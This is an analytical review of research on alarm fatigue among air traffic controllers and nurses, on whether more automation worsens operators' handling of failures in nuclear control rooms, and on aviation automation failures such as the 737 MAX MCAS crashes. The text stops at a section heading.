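*The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) describes a much worse alert. In the upper airspace of part of West Africa, a system produced 315 short-term conflict alerts between January and November 2023. Three experienced controllers reviewed them and found two valid. In 229 cases only one aircraft was present, but the system had plotted its radar position and the position it broadcast as two separate aircraft, then warned of a collision between them. Another 29 alerts involved no aircraft at all.

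Of 26 controllers who answered a survey, 19 said they usually analysed the alert before acknowledging it, and seven said they simply inhibited it. This looks like the laboratory effect, but nobody timed the controllers' responses, and two valid alerts would have been too few to measure anything. No incident occurred. The controllers had other alerts that worked accurately and warned of conflicts earlier, so neglecting this one made little difference on ordinary days. But it is meant to be the last barrier when everything else has failed, and the seven controllers who inhibit it may not have that protection.

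The alerts came only about once a day for the whole airspace. If controllers did learn to disregard the system because of them, it was more likely because nearly all the alerts were false than because they were frequent.

Conflict alerts were common at Reagan National Airport in Washington. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter collided there with an airliner about to land, killing all 67 people on both aircraft. According to The Spokesman-Review's *FAA ignored warnings before DCA crash, federal investigators say*, alerts can be heard nine times in the controller's transmissions in the last 18 minutes before the collision. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Wilson (2026) called desensitization "a concern" and noted that the alert looks and sounds the same no matter how severe the conflict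 is.

The timing does not suggest a slow response. According to the NTSB (2026), the alert for these two aircraft first activated 26 seconds before the collision. The investigators' analysis, given in Homendy's *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026), is that about 20 seconds before the collision the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they had the airliner in sight, and then told them to pass behind it. The crew did not hear most of that instruction because someone in the helicopter was pressing a microphone switch. They replied that they could see the airliner, and the controller accepted this and turned to another aircraft. The controller recalled noticing the conflict during a scan of the traffic. A study that measured only the time to the first response would have recorded a prompt one. If earlier alerts had any effect, it may have been on how seriously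 the controller took the situation after asking the question, and a recording cannot show that.

### Nurses on video

Hospitals call much the same idea alarm fatigue. Patient monitors sound when heart rate, oxygen level or breathing goes outside set limits, and when a sensor slips or the patient moves. In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) noted little evidence from hospitals that such alarms slow nurses down, and made an unusual effort to collect some.

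Researchers placed up to six cameras in each patient's room at a children's hospital and recorded 210 hours of care, involving 40 patients and 36 nurses. Half the sessions took place in intensive care and half on a general ward. Reviewers classed an alarm as actionable if it led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation at the bedside. Only 12.9% of alarms about patients' condition were actionable in intensive care, and 1.0% on the ward.

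The researchers then looked at potentially critical alarms that sounded while no clinician was in the room. They timed how long the nurse took to enter or look in, and counted the non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

| Non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care, median | Intensive care, modelled | Ward, median | Ward, modelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
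| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 2.8 min | 9.8 min | 7.7 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 5.3 min | 11.6 min | 11.5 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 8.5 min | 8.3 min | 15.6 min |

Modelled response time tripled in intensive care and doubled on the ward from the lowest to the highest exposure. The effect is large and in the same direction as in the laboratory. Bonafide and colleagues cite an earlier study of adults recovering from orthopaedic surgery, which also found slower responses for the patients with the most alarms.

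The pattern is less clear in the ward medians. With 80 or more recent alarms, the median response time was 8.3 minutes, slightly shorter than in the quietest group. The modelled time is long because a quarter of the alarms in this group went unanswered for almost an hour or more. Those 58 alarms probably came from a handful of patients, so one or two unusual afternoons could account for much of the result. The study was also too small to allow for differences between patients or in nurses' workload. A nurse who has just examined a restless but healthy child may reasonably ignore the next ten alarms from that room, which would look like alarm fatigue in the data. Only four of the 36 nurses thought that the cameras had made them respond faster.

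Bonafide and colleagues designed a larger study to deal with some of these problems. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) summarises the results. Between July 2014 and November 2015, the team filmed 100 children and 38 nurses in one unit. They used a statistical model to account for several influences at once. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports 551 hours of video. The monitors produced 11,745 alarms, about 21 per patient per hour, and only 50 were actionable.

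This time, the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours had no effect on response time. Other things did.

| Adjusted median response time | | |
|---|---|---|
| Type of alarm | Lethal heart rhythm: 1.2 min | Other: 10.4 min |
| Nurse's assignment | One patient: 3.5 min | More than two patients: 10.6 min |
| Nurse's experience | Under a year: 4.4 min | A year or more: 8.8 min |
| Earlier alarm that needed intervention | Yes: 5.5 min | No: 10.7 min |
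| Family in the room | No: 6.3 min | Yes: 11.7 min |

Bonafide and colleagues suggest that nurses use rules of thumb to judge whether an alarm is likely to be life-threatening. For example, a child who has already needed help today is more likely to need it again, and a parent at the bedside will probably shout if something is wrong. Such rules may vary from place to place. In *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, a study of a neonatal intensive care unit, a significant number of nurses reported responding faster when parents are present.

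The rules seem to have worked. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia reports that nurses answered actionable alarms in under one minute on average. This resembles the radar result, in which people also left most alarms waiting but responded promptly to the ones that mattered. However, the hospital average is based on 50 alarms at most and could hide a few dangerous delays.

The 2017 study is larger and better controlled than the 2015 study, so it deserves more weight. It does not support the idea that nurses respond more slowly after two hours with many useless alarms, but it leaves open the possibility that years of such alarms slow them down. Nurses in their first year responded twice as fast as the rest, which fits that explanation, but new nurses may also be less able to tell which alarms can wait.

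More recent data from emergency departments show a small effect. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish departments over two months. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm the most severe alarms and 132 seconds to confirm less severe ones. At the rates the researchers estimated, an extra 100 alarms an hour would add less than a second for the most severe alarms and about 21 seconds for the others. Busy hours have more patients as well as more alarms, so even this delay may not be due to alarm fatigue. The records also do not show which alarms were true. In interviews, some staff thought that frequent alarms delayed their responses to clinical alarms, while others believed that colleagues still reacted quickly to the most severe ones, which fits the recorded times better.

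### Do nurses respond faster when there are fewer alarms?

The clearest test would be to remove useless alarms from some wards, chosen at random, and see whether nurses there respond faster to the alarms that remain. Hospitals have found ways to remove such alarms. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a 2026 review, includes an American study in which changing the alarm limits for heart rate and breathing by 15% cut non-actionable alarms by 43%. But the studies of alarm limits and staff training in the review mostly measured the number of alarms, nurses' skills or their reported fatigue. They seldom measured how quickly anyone responded.

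In *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues (2026) put a laminated card under each monitor in one intensive care unit of an Istanbul hospital. The card reminded nurses to check the settings and silence unnecessary alarms. After 15 days, nurses in that unit responded 15% to 23% faster, depending on the type of alarm. Their response time for the most urgent alarms fell from 13 seconds to 10. Response times in three comparison units hardly changed.

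The study by Topçu and colleagues is weak evidence about the cry-wolf effect. Repeated alarms fell by only about 8% to 10%, and a card that reminds nurses to attend to alarms could speed up their responses even if the alarms stayed the same. The researchers assigned whole units to the two conditions, not at random, and observed each unit for only one day before and one day after. The comparison figures are also oddly stable. For medium-priority alarms, the average response time was 56.5 seconds on both days, with the same spread, and the average number of repeated alarms was identical to two decimal places. Two days on a busy unit would hardly ever match so closely, so these figures are a poor guide to what would have happened without the card.

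### Why wards and radar rooms might differ

The contrast between nurses and controllers is weaker now than it was in 2015, because the larger nursing study found no effect of recent alarms. Some difference may remain, and the quality of the alarms is an obvious possible explanation.

| Type of alarm | Real problem or correct reading | Useful or actionable | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict alerts, US en route centres | 55% | 13% | Wickens and colleagues; Allendoerfer and colleagues |
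| Conflict alerts, West Africa | 0.6% | unknown | Diack and colleagues |
| Patient monitors, intensive care | 76% | 13% | Bonafide and colleagues |
| Patient monitors, ward | 39% | 1% | Bonafide and colleagues |

The rows use different definitions, so only large differences between them mean much. Alarm quality could help explain why some West African controllers inhibit their alert. It does not explain why intensive care nurses slowed down in 2015 while controllers at the American centres apparently did not, because a similarly small share of alarms was useful in both places.

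Controllers also have information independent of the alert, because they can see the aircraft on their display before, during and after it. A nurse outside the room in the 2015 study received only a text message with the room number and the word "monitor", which didn't say what was wrong. Researchers have tested this explanation only indirectly. Controllers' early actions show that they use the display, and their behaviour changes when difficult flight paths make it harder to interpret. Yet Wickens and Colcombe's student pilots could also see the traffic, and they still complied less when false alerts increased. Having the information is therefore not enough to prevent the effect, at least for people who are busy with another task.

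To check an alarm, a controller only has to look at another part of the screen, but a nurse has to walk to the room and perhaps leave another patient. This should make nurses more selective about which alarms they check, and those with a single patient did respond three times as fast as those with more than two. But they also had less work, and no study described here varied how hard it was to check an alarm while keeping the workload the same.

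Wickens and Colcombe's first experiment tested the effect of workload, and pilots took longer to respond to conflicts when the joystick task was harder. This shows that busy people respond more slowly, but not that false alarms affect busy people more. The two air traffic studies did not relate controllers' responses to how busy they were.

The remaining factor is the frequency of alarms. A monitored child in Philadelphia set off an alarm about every three minutes, while the West African system gave one a day. Some control towers have alarm rates closer to the hospital's, such as Washington, which had nine alerts in 18 minutes. Bonafide and colleagues tested whether frequency affected nurses by sorting their response times by the number of recent alarms, and got a different answer each time. The air traffic studies compared facilities or counted responses but did not sort controllers' response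 times in this way, so they cannot show whether a controller who has just heard nine alerts is slower to act on the tenth.

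## Higher automation in nuclear control rooms

An alarm alerts operators to a problem but leaves them to work out what is wrong and what to do about it. More highly automated systems in nuclear control rooms may also diagnose the fault, choose a procedure or carry out its steps. Researchers have long disagreed about whether operators cope worse with a failure when automation has been doing more of the work.

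To compare systems, researchers usually divide work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A medical system, for example, could call attention to abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or deliver a drug through a pump. The machine can also have more or less authority at each stage. For example, it could offer a list of options or act unless someone vetoes it. The degree of automation is higher if the machine covers later stages, has more authority within a stage, or both. This scale ranks systems without measuring how far apart they are, and it can't rank two systems if one covers a later stage but has less authority.

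The lumberjack effect is the claim that a higher degree of automation improves routine performance but worsens performance when the automation fails. Christopher Wickens and colleagues named it after the idea that taller trees fall harder. The proposed mechanism is a loss of situation awareness. Operators who no longer choose the actions pay less attention to the process, so they know less about its state when they suddenly have to take over.

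### The meta-analysis of 18 experiments

In 2014 Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey combined 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and again by result. They treated two results as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant. They then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau (τ), which is 1 when the rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

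Suppose an experiment compares three degrees of automation, and only the highest produces significantly better performance. The automation ranks are 1, 2 and 3, and the performance ranks are 1.5, 1.5 and 3. Of the three possible pairs of conditions, two agree and one is tied. With the standard correction for ties,

τ = 2 / √(3 × 2) = 0.82.

Onnasch and colleagues averaged these values across experiments.

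| As automation increased | Experiments | Average τ | As predicted / no effect / opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 | 12 / 3 / 1 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 | 5 / 3 / 1 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 6 / 4 / 2 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 5 / 4 / 2 |

All four averages are in the predicted direction, but only the benefit to routine performance is well established. The p-value for performance after a breakdown was 0.03 in a one-sided test, which can detect only an effect in the predicted direction, and would be about 0.06 in a two-sided test. A one-sided test is defensible here because the prediction came first, but nine experiments are a small basis for a general rule.

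The method also discards the size of every effect. In an experiment with two conditions, any significant difference gives a τ of 1 or −1, and any other difference gives 0. A half-second delay can therefore count as much as a one-minute delay. An average τ of −0.34 measures how consistently performance after a breakdown got worse with more automation, but not by how much, so it can't be compared with a figure from a plant.

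Onnasch and colleagues also looked separately at six experiments in which the automation went from helping people understand a situation to helping them choose an action. The average τ for performance after a breakdown was −0.90, and they concluded that the danger is greatest when automation crosses this boundary. Designers might reasonably respond by keeping operators involved in decisions. But most of the six experiments did not measure performance after a breakdown, and the −0.90 appears to be the average of just two, both by the same group in Berlin.

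Fourteen of the 18 experiments tested students. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning examined the other four, of which two tested military personnel on drone tasks, one tested air traffic controllers and one tested airline pilots. More automation improved routine performance in one of these studies, worsened it in another and made no significant difference in the other two. Only the air traffic controller study measured performance after the automation failed, and it found no significant effect. They concluded that there was little evidence for the lumberjack effect in complex work.

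That is correct, but there was little evidence. One of the drone studies had six participants and the other had three in each condition. In both, and in the study of controllers, performance in difficult conditions tended to be worse with more automation, but the differences were not significant (p-values between 0.07 and 0.16). The ranking method scores each of these results as zero. Three such results do not establish an effect in professionals, but they are not evidence against one.

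### Automated procedures in two control room simulators

Jamieson and Skraaning asked whether the effect occurs among operators in a realistic control room. Much of their evidence comes from the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway whose laboratory has a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room and the plant it controls. In a 2018 presentation, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, they reanalysed four of the project's older studies.

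Two of these concerned computerized procedures. Nuclear operators follow written procedures for most of what they do, and a computer can display the steps, check plant readings against them or carry them out. The first experiment took place in 2001 or 2002 on a simulator at the French electricity company EDF. It compared three degrees of procedure automation. It measured workload, situation awareness, how long the scenario lasted, how quickly participants detected a fault, and how well experts thought they handled it.

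Participants worked more efficiently with a higher degree of automation when the automation was working normally, as the lumberjack effect predicts. But the degree of automation had no significant effect on their performance when something failed, or on their awareness or workload.

The participants' background is less clear. A table in the presentation lists them as licensed operators, but elsewhere the presentation describes them as mostly engineers, who worked alone instead of in crews and were not required to use the computerized procedures. The second description is probably right. It is more specific, it appears among the reasons why the experiment may have missed an effect, and the table uses the same words for the participants in both procedure experiments, which suggests that someone copied the entry. The experiment was also tiny. The published test statistic, F(2, 10) = 6.80, would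 fit six people who each worked with all three degrees of automation. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about either engineers or operators.

The second experiment, run at Halden in 2002, is much closer to real work. Eight crews of three licensed operators tested a reactor's pressure relief system, once by hand and once with each of three degrees of procedure automation. In each scenario a valve stuck open. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) reanalyzed the data in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. The degree of automation made no significant difference to how quickly the crews responded, how well they handled the fault or how heavy they found the workload. Situation awareness improved with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

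The statistical support for that improvement is weaker than it looks. The overall comparison of the four conditions gave F(3, 63) = 2.68, slightly below the roughly 2.75 needed for significance at the 0.05 level. Jamieson and Skraaning call the effect large because partial eta-squared, the share of the remaining variation that the automation accounts for, was 0.30. That figure comes from a separate test for a steady upward trend, whereas the overall comparison implies about 0.11. A trend test is appropriate if the researchers planned it, since the lumberjack effect predicts a steady change. The degrees of freedom in the overall test also fit 22 separate operators better than eight crews. Crew members share the same scenario and talk to each other, so treating their answers as independent would make the result look more certain than it is.

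The operators also rated their own experience. With more automation, they reported worse cooperation with the system and more difficulty carrying out the procedure. Both differences were clearly significant and fit the lumberjack effect.

### The search for operators who had lost track

In 2009 the Halden laboratory ran an experiment with far more automation. The automatic system took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% of reactor power while doing basic monitoring. The operators, who had never worked with automation that controlled the whole plant, had to help when systems failed. The researchers expected operators to be "out of the loop" at times, meaning they had lost track of the process and could not step in effectively.

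Jamieson and Skraaning first looked for episodes in which a crew might have been out of the loop, using signs of poor awareness or poor performance and the records of a process expert who had pressed a button during the scenarios whenever a crew seemed to have lost track. Experts then reviewed video, simulator logs and interviews to decide which episodes were genuine. They classed 127 cases as in the loop and 17 as probably out of the loop. After studying the 17 more closely, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent.

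This is a surprising result for operators who were new to such powerful automation. If the 144 cases were independent, finding no genuine episode would suggest a true rate below about 2%, but the same crews contributed repeatedly, so the cases were not fully independent. Each stage of the search could only remove candidates, so the search could not recover an episode that left no early sign, such as a crew losing track of the process for ten minutes while nothing went wrong. The study provides some evidence against the idea that high automation regularly leaves trained crews helpless. However, every crew had highly automated control, so the study cannot show whether operators would have done better with less automation and does not test the lumberjack effect.

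Another Halden study raises doubts about the scale of automation levels. In 1998 two process experts and a nuclear engineer classified six realistic scenarios by their level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to reproduce the classification from records of what the plant's automatic devices had done. The devices included controllers that hold a temperature or pressure steady, protections that keep the plant within safety limits, and programs that switch groups of components on and off. They tried counting activations, adding up durations, and subtracting the operators' manual work. The formulas disagreed with one another and with the experts, and almost any ranking of the scenarios was possible depending on the formula.

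Practitioners have had similar trouble. According to the 2013 report on cockpit automation that Jamieson and Skraaning cite, several airlines gave up policies based on a fixed hierarchy of automation levels because pilots combine the autopilot, autothrottle and other features in ways that don't form a single order. At a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the concept of automation levels useful, and nobody said yes. That is weak evidence against the concept, which could predict behaviour even if engineers dislike it. But researchers can't use plant data to test whether more automation makes failures worse if they can't rank the automation in a working plant.

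### The dispute over the second experiment

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues raised five objections to the Halden experiment with licensed crews. They welcomed the attempt to test professionals in a realistic setting but argued that the experiment had not tested their claim.

Their most important objection was that the scenarios involved the wrong kind of failure. A valve stuck open, but the computerized procedures kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the aid itself becomes unavailable or gives wrong advice. An aid that helps operators manage faults and keeps working might well improve their response to a stuck valve.

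This objection defeats the claim that the experiment contradicts the meta-analysis, because the meta-analysis defined failure as a complete breakdown of the automation that forced people to work by hand. Jamieson and Skraaning themselves classified the result in two ways. Their 2018 table lists the absence of a performance effect under routine performance and leaves the column for failures empty, but their 2020 article treats it as failure performance. The experiment is still informative about plants, where equipment often fails while the automation works as designed. In a 2024 classification of automation failures, Jamieson and Skraaning argued that researchers should count more such events as failures of automation. This wider definition makes the experiment more relevant to practice, but the experiment still does not test the meta-analysis's older, narrower claim.

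Wickens and colleagues also pointed out that the experiment did not measure routine performance, and that the lumberjack effect is a trade-off between routine and failure performance. This objection is only partly convincing, because if more automation makes failures harder to handle, the harm should be visible without a measure of the benefit. But without that measure, nobody can tell whether the crews relied on the aid enough for its failure to hurt them.

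The measure of situation awareness is harder to defend. After each scenario, operators answered a questionnaire about which plant readings had been important. Wickens and colleagues objected that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The answers may also reflect general knowledge of the plant. Because the questions came at the end, operators could also draw on what they learned while handling the fault, so their answers may not show what they knew when it began.

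Jamieson and Skraaning had anticipated some of this criticism. They noted that the questionnaire had detected differences between scenarios and had worked well in another Halden experiment. They later added that no measure of situation awareness is adequately validated for process control. If that is true, it is a reason to be cautious about every result on awareness, including theirs. The rise in questionnaire scores does not show that the crews were more aware of the plant's changing state, which is what the lumberjack effect concerns.

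Wickens and colleagues also thought Jamieson and Skraaning had dismissed the operators' own ratings too easily. The awareness questionnaire relied on the operators' judgment too, and its results were statistically weaker than those from the ratings, so it is inconsistent to treat the questionnaire as evidence against the lumberjack effect while giving the ratings almost no weight. Ratings can still be wrong, and a crew that finds a system awkward may perform well with it. It is fair to conclude that the operators experienced some of the predicted difficulties, and that these did not measurably affect how they dealt with the valve.

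The remaining objection is low statistical power, and it is decisive against the finding of no effect on performance. In a simple comparison of two degrees of automation, with eight crews each tested on both, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if its average was about 1.2 times its standard deviation across crews. If the average was half the standard deviation, conventionally called a medium effect, they would detect it less than a quarter of the time.

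Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) that the critique had misrepresented their work and gave them no reason to soften their conclusions. They saw no logical reason to dismiss null results as uninformative and suspected that the effects are trivially small outside the laboratory. They also argued that those who predict an effect bear the burden of proof.

The last argument is reasonable as a guide for designers. A company should not reject useful automation because of a rule that nobody has confirmed in a control room. But it also cannot assume that the automation is safe because a small experiment found no effect. Researchers would need an equivalence test to show that an effect is trivially small, and with eight crews, that test could succeed only if all the crews behaved very similarly.

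Some researchers have since suggested Bayesian statistics, which can measure support for the absence of an effect. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. A factor of 10 in favour of no effect means the data were ten times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. Researchers have to specify how large an effect might be, so the Bayes factor depends partly on that choice.

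This would make the dispute clearer, but the experiment would still provide only weak evidence of no effect. Even if the average difference between two degrees of automation had been exactly zero across the eight crews, the best possible result for Jamieson and Skraaning, the default Bayesian t-test would favour no effect by a factor of only about 3. That test allows for effects in either direction, with a prior probability of about half that an effect is smaller than 0.7 standard deviations. Someone who initially thought an effect was as likely as no effect would still give it a 25% probability.

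The repeated fault may also have hidden an effect. Each crew went through four scenarios, each with a stuck valve, so after the first one the crew had good reason to look for another. The crews also had no competing task of the kind that produced complacency in the multitask experiments.

### A simplified process with the expected trade-off

Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015), in *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, give a reason to doubt that the Halden studies rule out the lumberjack effect in process control. They built a simulation of a chemical plant at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, and trained 16 of the laboratory's employees to run it. Four of the employees had worked as process operators before. Participants had to keep seven tank levels, temperatures and concentrations within limits while customers changed their orders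 and pumps failed.

Every participant used four versions of the system, in which they controlled everything by hand, approved or rejected the computer's suggestions, chose which parts of the process to hand over (adaptable automation), or supervised a fully automatic plant. The table gives the average number of seconds per minute that something was outside its limits.

| Type of control | After a change in the order | After a fault |
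|---|---|---|
| Manual | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Computer suggests, operator approves | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Adaptable | 2.2 | 11.9 |
| Fully automatic | 1.0 | 16.7 |

The two columns show opposite trends, as the lumberjack effect predicts. After a fault, the process spent nearly three times as long outside its limits with full automation as with manual control. Unlike the average τ in the meta-analysis, these figures also allow a rough comparison of benefit and harm. In the ordinary minutes before a change of order, full automation reduced the time out of range by 5.7 seconds, but after a fault it added 10.9 seconds. By this measure, it did more good than harm unless faults came more often than about once every three minutes. The calculation assumes that every second out of range is equally bad, which would be wrong for a plant where a single long deviation could damage equipment.

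Le Blanc and colleagues reported averages without significance tests, and participants differed greatly. After a fault, the best participant was out of range for an average of 2 seconds and the worst for 35. One participant had 23 emergency shutdowns in 29 trials, about half of all the shutdowns that followed a fault. Participants' average time out of range after a fault also fell with practice, from 15.1 seconds on the first day to 8.1 on the fourth, so the gap between manual and automatic control might have narrowed with months of experience.

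The awareness results complicate Wickens and colleagues' third objection. Le Blanc and colleagues used a method much closer to the one Wickens and colleagues prefer, stopping the simulation without warning to ask which readings were out of range and what had happened recently. Scores differed very little between levels of automation. The average score on the question about current readings was 6.92 out of 7, with the lowest scores under manual control. On recent events, participants averaged 5.81 out of 6 with manual control and 5.73 with full automation. Le Blanc and colleagues point out that the first question is easy when the process is stable, because the right answer is that nothing is out of range. A better measure at Halden might therefore also have failed to find a loss of awareness, even if there was one.

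Adaptable automation did not avoid the trade-off either, although many researchers had hoped it would. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has reviewed the related idea of adaptive automation, in which the system changes its degree of automation when, for example, an operator's workload becomes too high.

The Idaho results may differ from Halden's because the Idaho participants were mostly novices working alone, while each Halden crew had three licensed operators. The type of fault may also matter, since the Idaho faults required people to override the automation and work by hand, whereas at Halden the aid kept working. Le Blanc and colleagues recommended further studies with real nuclear operators in a full-scale control room simulator. If those studies also made the automation fail, they could separate the effect of expertise from that of the type of failure.

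### Why evidence from plants is thin

Crews may behave differently in a full-scope simulator than in a plant, because they know that no real accident can follow and that the researchers have probably planned a problem. Pilots complied with collision warnings more often in a simulator than in flight, probably in part because they expected trouble. If nuclear crews are also more alert in simulators, an experiment could miss a lumberjack effect that occurs in plants. The operators at Halden also had little time to get used to the automation, while plant operators may work with the same system for years without seeing it fail. On the other hand, plant operators have time to learn a system's weaknesses, and they train regularly for failures. Nobody can tell from simulator results alone which of these influences is stronger.

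Direct evidence would have to come from plants, and the NRC has acknowledged that little of its guidance rests on nuclear data. Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues (2023) explain in *Systematic Human Performance Data Collection Using Nuclear Power Plant Simulator* that much of the NRC's guidance on control room design is based on other fields, such as aviation and defence. The rest is based on qualitative accounts of operating experience and a limited number of nuclear experiments.

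Like pilots' incident reports, accounts of operating experience cannot show how often operators notice a failure in time. Testing the lumberjack effect would also require knowing how many failures occurred under each degree of automation. Plants also differ in age, equipment, staffing and procedures, so simply comparing highly automated plants with others would not isolate the effect of automation.

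The NRC's systematic data do not come from observing normal work either. Hughes and colleagues list controlled experiments at Halden, a database of licensed operators' performance in training scenarios, and laboratory studies of novices outside the nuclear field. The training database could in principle provide far larger samples than eight crews. But training scenarios contain failures by design, so operators expect them. The records could also answer this question only if the scenarios varied the degree of automation and included failures of that automation.

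The NRC has tried to fill part of the gap through experiments with the University of Central Florida, in which students were trained to do simplified control room tasks on desktop computers and touchscreens. Watching for changes in the plant consistently produced a higher workload than checking readings or operating controls. That makes it a sensible task to automate, but if the aid failed, the operator could be left with the hardest part of the job. The experiments compared displays and tasks but did not compare degrees of automation.

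Hughes and colleagues gave the students only tasks that depend on rules and practised skills, because students lack the knowledge to reason about an unfamiliar problem in a reactor. Operators often need that kind of reasoning to recognise that an automated procedure has gone wrong and to work out what the plant is really doing. A later experiment in the same programme checked the findings from students by testing formerly licensed operators, again in a simulated control room (a full-scope simulator).

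## Failures staged in experiments and failures in the accident record

The dispute over the Halden experiment was partly about whether a stuck valve counts as an automation failure when the operators' computerized procedures keep working. The same issue arises outside nuclear power. Laboratory results on how operators respond to failures are a good guide to the field only if the staged failures resemble the ones operators face there.

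In a typical experiment, a participant practises with an aid for about an hour, and then the aid stops working or gives a wrong answer. The fault starts at a definite moment, everything else keeps working, and one action puts it right, so responses are easy to time and score. In the gauge-monitoring experiments, for example, participants only had to notice an off-centre pointer and press a key.

The psychologist Shayne Loft, who runs experiments with staged automation failures, wrote in 2024 that participants usually face a fixed number of failures at random moments, so all they can learn about the automation's reliability is how often it fails. In aviation and defence, Loft had seen people who knew their automation well enough to predict when they would have to intervene. Experiments in which participants can't make such predictions may underestimate how well people handle failures at work.

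Kanaan and Donmez reviewed 164 studies of automated driving and classified 93 staged failure events to see how varied they were. In 82 events the automation behaved in an unexpected or hidden way, and 22 were takeovers that a fault in the automation itself could have caused (some events fitted both descriptions). Only two studies used a failure caused by interaction between the automation and other parts of the system. At least in driving research, experimenters therefore stage other failures besides sudden loss of function, but the range is narrow.

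### What crews report when equipment malfunctions

*Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures, Malfunctions, and Systems Not Functioning* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023) analysed 20 incident reports from airline and charter crews about malfunctions that affected, or could have affected, their control of the aircraft. Most malfunctions began suddenly and clearly, as laboratory failures do. But in about half of them the crew had trouble working out what was wrong, because indications conflicted, came and went, or had no accompanying alert. Hardly any crews could fix the problem in flight, and most diverted or turned back.

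On one Boeing 737, the steering guidance on the captain's display began to disappear and reappear. The autothrottle then malfunctioned, a low fuel pressure light came on with 22,000 pounds of fuel on board, and a trim warning flickered although the aircraft's pitch and speed had not changed. The crew found no checklist that covered all these problems and returned to the departure airport. An experimenter would struggle to score their response, because the main decision was when to stop looking for the cause and land.

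The proportion of difficult cases may be too high because Chandra and colleagues excluded reports of 200 words or fewer, and simple failures take fewer words to describe. Checklists also worked well in most of the 20 events.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Skraaning and Jamieson (2024), in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, review three aviation events that do not fit a narrow definition of automation failure, which requires the automated aid itself to break down. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, describes their examples as cases where the automation worked as designed but received inaccurate data from another part of the system. The best known involves the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice within five months.

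The aircraft had a new automatic function, MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down when the aircraft seemed close to a stall. According to *Framing Automation and Human Error* (Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024), MCAS acted when the autopilot was off, the flaps were fully retracted and the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) was above a threshold. It then trimmed the aircraft nose-down for several seconds, repeating this if the conditions persisted. The original version did not check whether the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors agreed.

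On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, one of those sensors was defective. According to Chandra and colleagues, the captain's control column began to shake, warning of a stall, as the nose wheel left the runway. Several other warnings followed within seconds. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down, and the pilots countered it repeatedly. They were also trying to complete the checklist for unreliable airspeed, but the first officer could not remember the steps pilots must memorize and struggled to find the checklist. The pilots had no training on MCAS and no procedure for a false angle-of-attack reading. The aircraft crashed after about 11 minutes, killing everyone on board.

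Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing everyone on board. A sensor failed shortly after take-off, and the captain's control column shook for the rest of the flight. The crew also received warnings about ice protection, excessive speed and closeness to the ground. MCAS activated four times. The pilots tried four times to engage the autopilot and pulled back on the controls, but the forces became too great for them. Chandra and colleagues note that the crew omitted several actions that their training called for, and that the investigation did not fully examine why.

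Boeing's designers and test pilots had expected crews to treat an MCAS malfunction as runaway trim, a known fault with its own checklist. The failure they expected resembled a laboratory failure, with one fault and one remedy. But as van Paassen and colleagues point out, the faulty sensor also set off many alarms and instrument errors, so the pilots were already diagnosing other problems when MCAS acted. Their instruments also did not show the angle-of-attack signal. Someone who could see it might have inferred a sensor fault, because the signal indicated a stall while the aircraft was climbing and accelerating normally.

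Response time is hard to define here. It could be measured from when the control column first shook or from when MCAS first acted, and it could end at the first correction or at a correct diagnosis. The Lion Air pilots repeatedly corrected the trim but never identified the faulty sensor.

Crews can survive a failure that they do not understand. On Qantas Flight 72 in 2008, false angle-of-attack data and a software flaw made an Airbus A330 pitch down twice and set off a stream of alerts, many of them spurious. The captain could not diagnose the problem, but he flew by hand using the first officer's display and the standby instruments, and landed. These three accidents were among five that the FAA picked as pertinent examples, so they illustrate how complicated failures can become but cannot be used to estimate how often that happens.

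### The taxonomy and its critics

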